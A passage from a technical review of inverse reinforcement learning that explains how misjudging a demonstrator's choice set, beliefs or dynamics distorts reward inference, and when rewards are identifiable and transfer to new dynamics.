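| B3 | Overlaps with the person's set | Robot's set only | 2.059 |

The median regret was 0 in every class, so the wrong set usually did not change the robot's behavior enough to matter. A few cases in class B3 went very badly, which is not apparent from the averages. The worst had a regret of 24.7, compared with 1.6 for the worst in B2.

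These disasters happen when the person's best available route is the worst one in the robot's set. Freedman and colleagues describe a person who has two bad routes through lava and picks the slightly better one. The robot's set omits the other bad route and includes several shorter routes with less lava that the person could not take. The demonstrated route is the longest in the set and crosses the most lava, so the robot infers that the person likes lava and long trips. The parked van example leads to the same kind of backwards inference with just two routes.

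If the person would choose the same route from either set, swapping the two sets turns an A1 error into an A2 error and reverses the sign of the regret. Freedman and colleagues prove that the average regret is therefore zero when each pair of sets is as likely as its swapped version. In practice, engineers' mistakes are unlikely to be so evenly balanced. A standard reward-inference method includes everything the dynamics allow in the demonstrator's choice set, so it errs consistently in one direction.

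We also learn little from their random sets about which mistakes people's habits would cause. In a fifth grid, they tested one plausible habit by having the simulated person consider only routes that ended at the goal, because people tend to hear "goal" as "end". The robot treated the goal as one feature among several and also considered a route that avoided lava altogether. Because the person left out that one route, they gave a long demonstration through lava, and the robot's regret was 0.666, about a third of the bonus for reaching the goal.

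### The spilled coffee

In *I Know What You Meant*, Jonnavittula and Losey (2020) describe someone who uses a robot arm because of a disability and steers it with a joystick to teach it to carry a cup of coffee upright. The controls are so hard to use that even their best attempt spills three quarters of the coffee. A robot that assumes the person could have carried the cup perfectly will conclude that they wanted to spill it.

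The robot's inference depends heavily on what it thinks the person could have done. Suppose the reward is either the fraction of coffee kept or the fraction spilled, equally likely at first, and $\beta = 10$. The robot sees the person spill 75% of the coffee. If it thinks they could have spilled 0, 25, 50, 75 or 100%, it assigns a probability of 0.007 to their wanting to keep the coffee. If it knows that they could only have spilled 75 or 100%, the probability is 0.92.

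Since a robot will never know a person's abilities exactly, Jonnavittula and Losey asked whether it is safer to overestimate or underestimate the set of demonstrations the person could have given. Their analysis assumes that the demonstrator always picks the best option available and never rates two options equally. The demonstration then has a likelihood of 1 under any reward that makes it the best option in the robot's assumed set, and 0 under any other reward. They prove that overestimating the set can leave the robot certain of the wrong reward. If the robot underestimates the set, the worst that can happen is that it learns nothing. In the extreme case, the assumed set contains only the demonstration itself, so every reward explains it equally well and the robot's belief does not change.

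Another option is to wait for the person to reveal their choice set by demonstrating all of it, but this takes too long because people try to show good behaviour. If someone can either tilt the cup or flip it over, and $\beta = 5$, the chance that they flip it at least once in 50 demonstrations is at most 29%.

Their algorithm instead builds a small set of behaviors from the demonstrations by adding versions with random disturbances, versions that need fewer joystick commands, and versions in which the commands change less. This assumes that anyone who managed the demonstration could also have managed something sloppier or simpler. The sloppier versions spill more coffee, so the robot infers that the person was trying not to spill it.

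Jonnavittula and Losey tested this on simulated people in four tasks. In one task, the person had to avoid lava but could see only a short distance. In two others, the person had to balance a pole or land a spacecraft but could not change commands quickly enough. In the last, the person had to steer three cars one at a time. The algorithm recovered what these people wanted across a range of values of $\beta$. In a user study, 10 students used a two-axis joystick to teach a seven-joint robot arm three tasks, giving three to five demonstrations of each. The standard method, which assumes that the person could have shown anything, reproduced the flawed demonstrations. The new algorithm estimated the students' rewards more accurately and had lower regret, and the students rated it significantly higher than both comparison methods.

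These tests all favour low estimates of ability, because the researchers gave each person a handicap that prevented them from showing what they wanted. In one of the students' tasks, for example, moving the arm across the table also tilted the cup. None of the tests had a demonstrator who, like the courier on foot, could have done something else and chose not to. That choice is the only evidence of what the courier wants, and a robot that underestimates the courier's ability misses it.

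The demonstrator may also have been unable to take a simpler route. The smoothest path close to the courier's detour cuts the corners and crosses the edge of the flower bed. If an engineer generated that path with the legged robot's dynamics, the algorithm would add it to the cart courier's choice set, and the detour would again count as evidence for reward B. The students avoided this problem because they steered the learner's own body.

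### Why the two papers give opposite advice

Freedman and colleagues suggest erring towards a large choice set, while Jonnavittula and Losey recommend a small one. In Freedman and colleagues' four gridworlds, the robot tended to be overconfident when its choice set was too small and underconfident when it was too large. Jonnavittula and Losey prove the opposite relationship between set size and confidence.

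Their proof depends on perfect rationality ($\beta \to \infty$). Each reward is then either consistent with the demonstration or ruled out by it, and adding an option can only rule out more rewards, so the learner is always at least as confident as before. Freedman and colleagues' robot allows for mistakes, so $\beta$ is finite and no reward is ever ruled out completely. An extra option then makes the demonstration less likely under every reward. If the likelihood falls most under the reward that was most probable, the learner becomes less sure.

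In the garden, this could happen if the walking courier had many good ways around the bed. Suppose the learner's belief in B is 0.9975, and we then add 99 clear paths, each slightly longer than the one the courier took. With $\beta = 1$, a courier with reward B would spread their trips almost evenly over all 100 paths, so the likelihood of the recorded path under B falls to about 0.01. Under A it falls only from 0.0025 to 0.0020, because a courier with that reward would nearly always cross the bed. The belief in B therefore drops to 0.83. If the courier were perfectly rational, they would never choose a longer path, so the learner would be certain of B with or without the extra paths.

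A finite $\beta$ makes this reversal possible but doesn't guarantee it. Even with $\beta = 1$, the learner became more confident when it assumed the cart courier could cross. Jonnavittula and Losey's simulated people also made mistakes, and robots that overestimated them were still overconfident. The effect depends on which options the learner adds, so neither paper supports a general rule that larger sets of options make real learners more or less confident.

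The papers agree more about which errors do harm. Freedman and colleagues found high average regret only when the robot's set contained a better option that the person lacked, and the coffee example has the same structure. Extra options that are worse than the demonstration usually help, because they stop the robot from treating the demonstration as the worst choice available. Jonnavittula and Losey's algorithm works by adding such options.

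An engineer could therefore include plenty of inferior options and be wary of superior ones. But it is hard to tell which kind a shortcut is. Crossing the flowers is better than the detour under reward A and worse under reward B, and the learner is trying to find out which reward the courier has.

### Demonstrators who misjudge or overlook a route

A courier may be physically able to cross the bed but believe it is a bog. Suppose they think crossing would take 15 steps when it would really take 4. With $\beta = 1$, someone who cares only about speed would take the path with probability 0.993. The path is therefore nearly as likely under A as under B, so the belief in B should rise only from 0.5 to 0.502. A learner that knows the ground is firm, and assumes the courier knows it too, would again raise its belief in B to 0.9975.

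Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018), in *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, model people whose actions make sense given what they believe about the dynamics. The probability that a person takes action $a$ in state $s$ is proportional to $e^{Q(s,a)}$, where

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}_{s' \sim \tilde T(\cdot \mid s,a)}\big[R(s,a,s') + \gamma V(s')\big]$$

$\tilde T$ is the person's belief about which state will follow, $R$ is the reward, and $V$ is the value they expect from the next state onwards. Ordinary reward inference uses the true dynamics instead of $\tilde T$, so it has to attribute every action that results from a mistaken belief to a preference or a slip.

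Their method first estimates $\tilde T$ from people's actions on tasks whose rewards are already known, choosing the $\tilde T$ that makes those actions most probable. It needs several such tasks, because with only one, any action could be explained by a belief that every action leads straight to the target. It then uses this estimate to infer rewards in new tasks. In a simulated grid world, standard reward inference failed to learn the right reward from a misguided demonstrator but succeeded when it used the estimated beliefs. Estimating rewards and beliefs together did better than chance but much worse than this two-stage approach.

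Reddy and colleagues then had 12 people play Lunar Lander, a game about landing a spacecraft with three thrusters. The players crashed often, apparently because they underestimated gravity. Using their method, the researchers found that the players' actions would have suited a slower version of the game. The method then helped players by estimating where they expected each action to lead and substituting the action that would actually lead there. With this help, players landed successfully significantly more often. On a seven-point scale, their agreement that the game had carried out their intended actions rose from 2.75 to 5.25. This is good evidence that real people act on wrong beliefs about dynamics and that a machine can estimate those beliefs. It is weaker evidence about inferring rewards, since the players' goal was known.

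People may also be wrong about what the learner can physically do. In *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024), simulated people compare short runs by a robot, and one of them wrongly believes that the robot can go through walls. The method accounts for what each person expects to happen after a run stops, and it can recover the reward despite the false belief. However, it relies on people choosing between two runs they can see, which removes most of the doubt about which options they were choosing from, whereas a demonstration doesn't show what the alternatives were.

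Other demonstrators don't notice the route, like the shopper who missed the cheaper peanuts. In *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning*, Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues (2025) simulated drivers who plan as if some objects on the road were not there. One driver tended to overlook ice and so drove over it. The researchers gave a reward-inference method the driver's true reward and let it add a bonus for driving on ice. The best-fitting reward still produced different behavior from the driver's, and sometimes the simulated car failed to reach the destination. A reward that treats inattention as a preference may therefore not even predict what the person will do.

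Banerjee and colleagues could often estimate what simulated drivers tended to overlook. Their method used 125 drives by each of 1,000 drivers and recovered biases about ice and traffic cones well. It did worse on parked cars, because the penalty for hitting one was so large that the drivers paid attention to them whatever their bias. The researchers assumed the reward was known, and they have not yet tested the method on human driving.

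A demonstrator can also discover a route halfway through the recordings. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) points out that earlier work, including that of Reddy and colleagues, treats a person's policy as fixed, and it studies people who are still learning. If a courier first notices on Friday that the bed is narrow enough to step over, they chose Friday's detour from a larger set of options than Monday's.

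### Estimating what a demonstrator can do

Sometimes an engineer can look up the demonstrator's abilities. The cart's wheels are a known size, and anyone can check whether they would sink into a flower bed. People's abilities vary more and are harder to measure, so in 2026 two groups tried to estimate a partner's abilities from behaviour.

In *Partner Capability Estimation for Task-Agnostic Adaptation in Ad-Hoc Teamwork*, Tisnikar, Swieczkowska and colleagues (2026) give the example of a household robot whose human partner keeps avoiding one part of the home. The partner may be following a plan or may be unable to work there. The paper's method represents the partner's abilities as a list of yes-or-no entries, such as whether the partner can pick things up in the kitchen. It tries many lists, simulates how the pair would do the task under each, and keeps the lists whose simulations resemble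 what happened.

In a simulated flat where the partner could have up to 20 abilities, the robot's estimates of those abilities were almost perfect after five tasks. A comparison robot that assumed its partner had every ability never corrected that assumption. Another, which credited its partner only with abilities it had seen them use, reached accurate estimates more slowly. Jonnavittula and Losey compared these same two errors.

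Abilities were much harder to infer from real people. Fifteen people played a cooking game with some of their ten abilities switched off, producing 225 recordings. They often did the task in ways the simulation hadn't predicted, so the original method rejected correct lists of abilities. A second version compared each recording with up to 50 different ways of doing the task. For three patterns of missing abilities, this cut the share of wrong entries from 0.49 to 0.29, from 0.75 to 0.39, and from 0.46 to 0.27. But in the first and third patterns only three abilities were missing, so the second version did barely better than assuming that everyone had all ten, which would have made 0.3 of the entries wrong.

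Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Watch, Infer, Coordinate*, found that watching how others work around someone's limits helps to identify those limits. In their simulations, two robots carry an object together, and one has a hidden fault, such as a joint that turns only part of the way. A third robot watches them, then replaces the healthy robot in a new task with obstacles. The faulty robot may have avoided a movement because it couldn't make it or because the task didn't require it. Its partner's compensating movements help to distinguish between these explanations. With two fixed arms, watching both robots instead of only the faulty one roughly halved the error in the estimated limits.

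In the hardest setting, where the arms were on moving bases, eight demonstrations reduced the error to 0.009 on a scale from 0 to 1. The new helper then succeeded in 63% of trials with obstacles, compared with 70% for a helper that knew the true limits and 26% for one that knew nothing about them. Behaviour cloning never succeeded on the new tasks. The demonstrations came from the same model of behaviour that the method assumed, an advantage it would not have with people.

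Both groups told the learner what the pair was trying to achieve. Tisnikar and colleagues assumed that the whole reward was known and left estimating abilities and preferences together for later. Reward inference usually requires the opposite, a known choice set and an unknown reward. For the courier, both may be unknown. The most practical approach is to learn about the person's limits in tasks where their aim is obvious, then apply that knowledge where it isn't, as Reddy and colleagues did. For example, if the courier also refuses to take the cart across a bare patch of soil, the wheels are probably the reason.

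### Whether state matching avoids the problem

A learner that matches states never estimates the demonstrator's choice set, so it can't get it wrong. It follows the courier's path whether the courier had a cart or walked. It also can't reach the absurd conclusions of class B3. It crosses only as much lava as the person did, whereas a robot that infers that the person likes lava may look for more.

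But a state-matching learner behaves like one that overestimates what the demonstrator could have done. Jonnavittula and Losey found that robots which assumed their users could show anything learned to copy what the users showed. In the garden, the robot that wrongly believes the cart could have crossed also ends up on the courier's path. State matching treats every state the demonstrator didn't visit as one to avoid, whether or not they could have visited it. A robot that matches the spilled coffee will spill coffee, and one trained on the day the van was parked will keep walking through the flowers after the van has gone. The assumption is now part of the objective rather than the calculation, so it is harder to see, and no evidence about the demonstrator's abilities can change it.

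Imitation methods can take such evidence into account. *Counterfactual Behavior Cloning* (2025) pairs each recorded action with a set of other actions that the demonstrator may have meant to show. Ordinary behaviour cloning is the special case where that set contains only the recorded action. Someone still has to decide how wide each set should be, and a good choice depends on what the demonstrator was able to do.

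Matching only the outcome has the opposite problem, because it ignores a detour even when the demonstrator could have taken the shortcut. A courier on foot could walk around the flowers every day for a year, and a robot that has to reproduce only the parcel's final position would still go straight across them.

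## Whether one demonstrator's behaviour can determine the reward

Suppose the learner has a correct model of every route the courier could take and how often the courier slips, along with unlimited recordings that give the exact probability of each action in each state. It still can't determine the courier's reward, because many rewards produce exactly that behaviour. This ambiguity matters because some of those rewards produce the same behaviour only under the courier's dynamics, and would send a robot with legs to different places.

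One demonstrator's behaviour leaves the reward ambiguous for two reasons. It contains no information about rewards in states the demonstrator could not reach, and a change called potential shaping can move reward from one moment to another without affecting any choice. Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) proves that there is no other ambiguity if the demonstrator's starting point and dynamics stay the same and their mistakes follow the maximum-entropy model.

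The cart never enters the flower bed, so the reward there could be −20, 0 or +20 without changing the recordings. If it were +20, a legged robot would walk in and stay there. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) give the general rule that nobody can recover a state's reward from a demonstrator's behaviour if the demonstrator cannot reach that state from its start.

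### Potential shaping

Shaping affects the reward even in states that the demonstrator visits every day. It adds $\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$ to the reward for each step, where $\Phi$ is some function of the state. Moving to $s'$ adds $\gamma\Phi(s')$, and the next step subtracts $\Phi(s')$, which is discounted by $\gamma$ because it comes one step later. The two amounts cancel, so shaping doesn't change how one route compares with another.

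Suppose a demonstrator has two buttons. Button $a$ leads to state $x$ and button $b$ leads to state $y$, and then the episode ends. The reward is 1 for being in $x$ and 0 for being in $y$. We can shape this reward, without discounting, using a potential $\Phi$ that is 1 in $x$ and 0 everywhere else. Pressing $a$ then gives $0 + 1 - 0 = 1$, and being in $x$ gives $1 + 0 - 1 = 0$, the same as being in $y$.

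Both rewards explain the demonstrator's behaviour equally well. With $\beta = 1$, a Boltzmann-rational demonstrator would press $a$ 73% of the time under either of them, so even the mistakes look the same. Now suppose the learner's buttons have swapped effects, so that $a$ leads to $y$ and $b$ leads to $x$:

| Reward the learner maximises | Demonstrator's best button | Learner's best button | State the learner reaches |
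|---|---|---|---|
| 1 for being in $x$ | $a$ | $b$ | $x$ |
| 1 for pressing $a$ | $a$ | $a$ | $y$ |

The second reward encodes the button's old effect. A learner that maximises it acts as behaviour cloning would and ends up in the worthless state, whereas one that matched states would press $b$ and reach $x$.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch work out how much freedom remains. With 20 states and 5 actions, a reward consists of 100 numbers, one for each action in each state. The action probabilities in a state must add up to one, so the demonstrator's behaviour supplies only 80 independent numbers, which leaves 20 free. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that these correspond to $v(s)$, the return that the demonstrator expects from each state onwards:

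$$r(s,a) = \lambda \log \pi(a\mid s) + v(s) - \gamma \sum_{s'} T(s'\mid s,a)\, v(s')$$

Here $\pi$ is the demonstrator's policy, $T$ gives the dynamics, and $\lambda$ sets how random the demonstrator's choices are. Any choice of $v$ produces a reward that explains $\pi$ perfectly. Behaviour shows how much better one action is than another, but not how much of that advantage comes immediately rather than later.

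A demonstrator who always takes the best action leaves the reward even more uncertain, because they never show how close the alternatives were in value. Most of the theory therefore assumes some randomness in the demonstrator's choices.

### When a reward on states is portable

AIRL avoids the misleading reward in the button example because it scores only states. Fu and colleagues prove that such a reward is portable, but their proof assumes that the true reward also depends only on the state and that the dynamics link all the states through shared starting points.

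Suppose AIRL recovers a reward $r'(s)$ that explains the behaviour, while the true reward is $r(s)$. The difference between them must then have the form of shaping, for some function $f$:

$$r'(s) - r(s) = \gamma\,\mathbb{E}\big[f(s')\mid s,a\big] - f(s)$$

The left side doesn't depend on the action, so the right side can't either. If the dynamics are deterministic, $f$ must have the same value in every state the agent can reach from $s$ in one step. When all the states are linked, $f$ is the same everywhere, and the two rewards differ only by a constant.

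Fu and colleagues checked this in random environments with 16 states and 4 actions, where the true reward was 1 in a single state. AIRL with a state-only reward recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on it under new dynamics was optimal. When the reward could also depend on actions, AIRL learned a shaped version, and the new policy was only slightly better than acting at random. Ni and colleagues rely on the same condition for the reward that f-IRL learns, so starting from state matching does not avoid the problem.

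The condition can fail even on squares that the courier crosses every day. Suppose the garden grid is coloured like a chessboard, with the gate on a white square. If the courier moves only up, down, left or right and never waits, every step changes the colour. No square leads to both a black and a white one, so the two colours are not linked. Adding 5 to the reward of every white square and subtracting 5 from every black one doesn't change the courier's behaviour, because each route from the gate to the door has an even number of steps, half of them onto each colour, so the changes cancel. But a robot that can step diagonally can stay on white squares. Under reward A, each of its steps now has a reward of 4 instead of −1, so it would wander forever and never deliver the parcel.

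Letting the courier wait in any square would fix this, because a white square would then lead to itself as well as to black ones. Fu and colleagues suggest the same remedy.

Behaviour can also fail to determine the reward when actions have random effects, because only the average of $f$ over the possible next states then has to be the same for each action. In the extreme case, an environment has only one action, which can lead to any state. All the states are linked, but the demonstrator has no choices to make, so their behaviour reveals nothing about the reward. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch use this example to show that Fu and colleagues' condition is not sufficient. They prove that it is sufficient if the dynamics are deterministic, or if each state has at least as many truly different actions as possible next states.

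Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, defend AIRL but agree that its condition needs repair. In their counterexample, one of three states leads to all three with equal probability, and the other two lead only to themselves. All three are linked, but AIRL may not recover a portable reward. They propose requiring instead that

$$\operatorname{rank}(P - I) = |S| - 1$$

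where $P$ contains the transition probabilities under the demonstrator's policy, $I$ is the identity matrix and $|S|$ is the number of states. This doesn't solve the problem of the single action. If that action leads from each of three states to all three with equal probability, the rank is 2, as required, but the demonstrator still has no choices to reveal anything.

Some reinforcement learning algorithms give the learner a bonus for acting randomly. Zhang and colleagues also prove that if AIRL trains its policy with such an algorithm, but the demonstrator was maximising only reward, the recovered reward contains an extra term that depends on the demonstrator's policy, and therefore on the old dynamics. They recommend learning the reward with an algorithm that lacks the bonus, then training the new policy with one that has it.

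AIRL also assumes that the reward depends only on the state, which no recording can confirm. The demonstrator in the button example may enjoy pressing $a$ for its own sake. A reward on states alone would then be wrong, and the learner should still press $a$ after the swap.

### No guarantee without further assumptions

*Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Skalse and Abate, 2024) considers three standard models of a demonstrator's behaviour: optimal, Boltzmann-rational and causal maximum-entropy. If rewards can also depend on actions and the states they lead to, none of these models can guarantee that an inferred reward still works under new dynamics or a new discount factor.

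It is hard to determine the reward from one demonstrator's behaviour partly because that behaviour depends only on average rewards. Suppose an action leads to $x$ or $y$ with equal probability. A reward of 10 for arriving in $x$ and −10 for arriving in $y$ averages zero, so it produces the same behaviour as no reward at all. If the action always leads to $x$ under the new dynamics, a learner that inferred the first reward will value the action at 10, although the demonstrator may have been indifferent between $x$ and $y$. Larger numbers, or the same numbers with their signs swapped, could make the action seem as good or as bad as we like.

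If the learner's discount factor differs from the demonstrator's, the shaping terms no longer cancel. For example, if the demonstrator's is 0.9 and the learner's is 0.5, each step leaves an extra reward of $0.4\,\Phi(s')$. The learner then favours states with a high $\Phi$, whether or not the demonstrator valued them.

How much this matters depends on how the inferred reward will be used. Skalse and Abate note that it can be useful for imitation even if it isn't the demonstrator's real reward. A learner that will take routes the demonstrator never took needs a reward closer to the real one, at least in the states along those routes.

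### Watching the same preferences under other dynamics

Recordings made under different dynamics can often remove the ambiguity, but more recordings from the same garden can't. In the button example, one recording after the swap would show whether the demonstrator values $x$ or likes pressing $a$, because only a demonstrator who values $x$ would switch to $b$.

With one demonstrator, the formula with $v$ has one unknown number per state. A second demonstrator with the same reward but different dynamics adds another unknown per state, but also gives a second expression for the reward. The two expressions must be equal for every action in every state, so 20 states and 5 actions give 100 equations for 40 unknowns. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch prove that these equations determine the reward up to a constant, as long as the two environments differ enough to rule out other solutions.

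Changing how patient the demonstrator is can also be enough to tell a reward for the state from a reward for the press. Suppose the state's reward arrives one step after the button press, the discount factor is 0.9, and $\beta = 1$. A demonstrator who values $x$ at 1 presses $a$ 71% of the time, and so does one who gets 0.9 from the press itself. With a discount factor of 0.5, the first demonstrator presses $a$ only 62% of the time, while the second still presses it 71% of the time.

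One demonstrator in one environment can also be enough if the task has a known deadline and the reward stays the same throughout, because behaviour changes as the deadline approaches. If the session ends right after the button press, before $x$ can yield any reward, someone who values $x$ has no reason to prefer either button, but someone who likes pressing $a$ still presses it. Cao, Cohen and Szpruch show that with deterministic dynamics it is enough if the demonstrator can wait at the start, can reach every state from there, and has at least one step more than the furthest state requires. The observer also needs to know what the final state is worth. A courier with a cart does not meet these conditions, however tight the deadline, because the cart can't reach every square.

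Rolland, Viano and colleagues (2022), in *Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, turned the requirement of sufficiently different environments into something an engineer can check. If $T^1_a$ and $T^2_a$ are the transition matrices for action $a$ in the two environments, $\gamma_1$ and $\gamma_2$ are the discount factors, and there are $k$ actions, the reward is identifiable up to a constant exactly when

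$$\operatorname{rank}\begin{pmatrix} I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_1} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_1}\\ \vdots & \vdots\\ I-\gamma_1 T^1_{a_k} & I-\gamma_2 T^2_{a_k}\end{pmatrix} = 2|S| - 1$$

The matrix has one column for each unknown, and its rank must be one less than the number of columns because one constant can't be determined from behaviour. In 100 trials with random dynamics, 18 states and 5 actions, the rank was always the required 35. In a grid of 100 squares, two environments were enough to determine the reward up to that constant, even though they differed only in how often a move failed to go as intended.

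Some rewards can't be determined however many demonstrators we watch. Rolland and colleagues prove this for environments with a variable that changes regardless of what anyone does, such as the weather. Suppose a timer runs the garden sprinklers. The courier can't affect the timer, so we can't tell from the courier's route whether they like having the sprinklers on.

This needn't matter if the learner can't affect the variable either. In a grid with changing wind, Rolland and colleagues never recovered the full reward. But after they had observed four demonstrators in different wind patterns, a policy trained on the recovered reward was optimal in a pattern none of them had faced. They prove that rewards learned in two environments are guaranteed to work in a third if and only if a demonstration in the third would not narrow the reward any further. Recordings of couriers without access to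 the tap are therefore not enough for a robot that can turn off the sprinklers, because a courier with access would reveal something new by using the tap or leaving it alone.

### How different the environments must be

Environments that differ only slightly can satisfy the rank condition, but a finite number of recordings from them isn't fully informative. *Towards the Transferability of Rewards Recovered via Regularized Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour, 2024) gives an example with two states and two actions, where the true reward is 1 in one of the states. In the first environment, the actions have no effect. In the second, one action in one state changes the transition probabilities by a small amount $\beta$ (not a rationality parameter here). The rank condition holds for every $\beta$ above zero.

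If $\beta = 0.01$, a demonstrator with the true reward would take the action that matters about 49.8% of the time, and one with the exact opposite reward would take it 50.2% of the time. Telling the two apart with any confidence would take tens of thousands of recorded choices. An algorithm could easily return the opposite reward, and optimizing that reward would lead to bad results in a third environment where actions make a real difference.

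Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour therefore measure how different two environments are with *principal angles*. In each environment, the changes to the reward that leave behaviour the same form a flat space, like a line or a plane but with more dimensions. Principal angles describe how two such spaces are oriented relative to each other. The smallest angle is always zero, because adding a constant to the reward doesn't change behaviour in either environment. If the second angle is also zero, some other change to the reward leaves behaviour the same in both environments. If the second angle is small but not zero, some other change comes close to doing so.

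Suppose an algorithm returns a reward under which each of two demonstrators falls short of optimal by at most $\hat\varepsilon$. A learner that uses this reward under any dynamics then loses at most

$$\varepsilon = \frac{\hat\varepsilon}{\eta\,\sigma\,\sin^2(\theta_2/2)}$$

where $\theta_2$ is the second principal angle, and $\eta$ and $\sigma$ are constants that depend on the problem and on how random the demonstrators are. Reducing the angle from 60 degrees to 6 makes the bound about 90 times as large.

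With a single demonstrator, Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour can guarantee that the learned reward transfers only if the new dynamics are similar to the old ones. Their bound in this case includes a term that grows with the largest principal angle between the old and new dynamics, and better data does not reduce this term. A reward learned from one courier should therefore still work if the courier's cart is slightly heavier.

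They tested the theory in a windy grid, with one demonstrator facing a north wind and the other an east wind. Stronger wind made the angle larger, and the learned reward then transferred better to a south wind and to a windless grid where the actions had exchanged effects, much like the two buttons. However, the bounds have such large constants that an engineer couldn't use them to decide how many recordings to collect.

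The theory also assumes that every policy visits every state for some minimum share of the time. The bound has the square of this share in its denominator, so halving the share makes the bound four times as large. In the example of the cart and the flower bed, the share is zero, so the bound is infinite.

### Choosing where to watch

If different dynamics reveal different parts of the reward, it makes sense to choose them carefully. Villin and colleagues let the learner pick the demonstrator's next environment from a fixed list. A robotics lab could easily vary the environment by changing an object's mass or friction, whereas each demonstration takes a skilled person's time.

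Their method measures how much an environment $P$ can reveal by the curvature of the demonstrator's best achievable return as the reward parameters $\theta$ change:

$$H_P(\theta) = \nabla^2_\theta V^*_P(\theta)$$

A high curvature in some direction means that a small change to the reward in that direction would visibly change behaviour. The curvature is zero for shaping and for rewards in unreachable states, and the method ignores those directions so that noise in the recordings can't push the estimate along them. If $H_k$ is the total curvature from the first $k$ demonstrations, the value of watching the demonstrator in $P$ next is

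$$g_k(P) = \left\lVert H_k^{-1/2}\, H_P\, H_k^{-1/2} \right\rVert$$

(with a pseudo-inverse where $H_k$ has zeros). This score is large if behaviour in $P$ depends on parts of the reward that the learner can infer little about from earlier recordings. The learner first tries each environment in turn to get a rough estimate, then repeatedly picks the most informative one and updates the reward. The experiments used a variant of the score that accounts for all directions, not only the least explored.

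Villin and colleagues assume a reward that is a weighted sum of known features, and a demonstrator whose degree of randomness is known. After $n$ rounds with $m$ recordings each, the learner's loss under any dynamics $P$ is, with high probability,

$$\tilde O\!\left(\frac{d_\star\, d_U}{n\,m}\right) + O\big(g_\perp(P)\,B^2\big)$$

The first term covers what the available environments can reveal. It depends on $d_U$, the number of reward directions they can identify, and on $d_\star$, a related measure of noise. Ignoring logarithms, doubling the number of recordings halves this term. The second term is a bias that no number of recordings can reduce; only adding other environments to the list can. In this term, $g_\perp(P)$ measures how much behaviour in $P$ depends on parts of the reward that none of the available environments reveal, and $B$ is the largest possible size of the reward parameters.

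A wrong model of the demonstrator also adds error that more recordings don't remove. If the demonstrator is slightly mistaken about the task, or more random than the learner assumes, the bound gains a term proportional to the demonstrator's own shortfall.

Their comparison of reward inference with behaviour cloning on 1,000 unseen sets of dynamics used two kinds of list. The ten environments on a list were either uniformly diverse, meaning that all pairs differed to about the same degree, or arbitrarily diverse, with some environments much more isolated than others. The table shows the worst loss after 100 demonstrations, again multiplied by 100 and averaged over 20 runs:

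| Method | Uniformly diverse list | Arbitrarily diverse list |
|---|---|---|
| Reward inference, active choice from the start | 2.86 | 12.63 |
| Reward inference, active choice after trying each in turn | 2.93 | 13.63 |
| Reward inference, an earlier way of choosing environments | 3.32 | 16.52 |
| Reward inference, each environment in turn | 3.15 | 19.59 |
| Reward inference, one environment | 18.18 | 24.36 |
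| Behaviour cloning, one environment | 15.05 | 20.01 |
| GAIL, one environment | 26.62 | 96.06 |
| RIME, one policy imitating demonstrators in several environments | 4.91 | 24.47 |

Reward inference from one environment also did worse than behaviour cloning on the uniformly diverse list, and the gaps on both lists were many times the standard error. This is probably because the learner optimises the errors in the inferred reward, which matter most where the new dynamics differ from the old.

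Most of the improvement on the uniformly diverse list came from using varied environments. Using each environment in turn did nearly as well as choosing actively, and even RIME, which learns no reward, lost far less than reward inference from one environment. On the other list, taking turns barely beat cloning a demonstrator from a single environment, and choosing environments well clearly improved the results.

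Principal angles did not predict which lists would work better. The second angle averaged 0.03 radians on the uniformly diverse lists and 0.57 on the others, but every method had a lower loss with the uniformly diverse ones. This is consistent with Schlaginhaufen and Kamgarpour's theorem, in which a large angle is sufficient for good transfer but is not shown to be necessary.

The table shows that one environment is a weak basis for reward inference, but not whether state matching would have done better, because none of the baselines was retrained to match the demonstrated states in each new environment. Behaviour cloning and RIME each used one fixed policy in all the new environments. For GAIL, Villin and colleagues trained new policies on its learned score, which is a poor reward once GAIL's own training has ended. A method like SAIL would instead have trained again under each new set of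 dynamics, to reach the recorded states with whatever actions now led there.

A second experiment used 100 small mazes with three goals of unknown value. Choosing mazes actively from the start did as well with 20 recordings as taking turns did with 100. The method often picked mazes where walls cut off every goal. With nothing to aim for, the demonstrator wandered at random, which showed that the ordinary squares were all worth the same. A demonstrator who can't succeed may still reveal a lot about the value of the places they can reach.

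### Shortcuts through known and unknown states

Reward inference can justify a more capable learner taking a shortcut that no demonstrator took, depending on where the shortcut goes. Suppose a low wall separates two paved squares that the courier uses on different days. The cart has to go around the wall, but the robot can step over it. Recordings from varied gardens could establish the reward for each square and the penalty for each step, and the robot could then work out that stepping over is better. It would need to assume only that the courier doesn't mind it stepping over a wall.

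The flower bed is different, because the shortcut passes through states where no cart has been. Seeing a hundred more gardens with carts and flower beds wouldn't help. In Villin and colleagues' bound, the value of the bed falls entirely within the bias term, which grows with the square of how much the courier might care about the bed. To reduce that term, the learner has to see someone who could enter the bed, such as the same courier on foot. Otherwise, it needs a rule for acting while several rewards remain possible.

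An engineer can get around this by assuming that different places share features. If the courier steers around a lawn that the cart could easily have crossed, that suggests they care about plants, and a feature such as "drives over plants" would extend the lesson to the flower bed. Rolland and colleagues could not identify the full reward in a model of a firm's investment decisions, but it became fully identifiable once they assumed that it was a weighted sum of three known quantities. Villin and colleagues' experiments had no shared features, since every action in every state had its own reward. In the garden, the answer would then depend on whether the courier thinks of a lawn and a flower bed as the same kind of thing, which the engineer has to guess because the recordings don't show it.

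## Whether the route was part of what the demonstrator wanted

A courier who went around a flower bed they could have crossed may have cared about the path only as a way to reach the door. If they followed the paving out of habit, they would probably be happy for a legged robot to go another way, and a robot that matches only the outcome can do so.

The courier's path may instead reflect an unstated limit, such as keeping off the flowers. In that case, the robot should stay out of the flower bed but can otherwise take any route. Matching the courier's states would protect the flowers, but it would also keep the robot from stepping over a low wall that nobody cares about.

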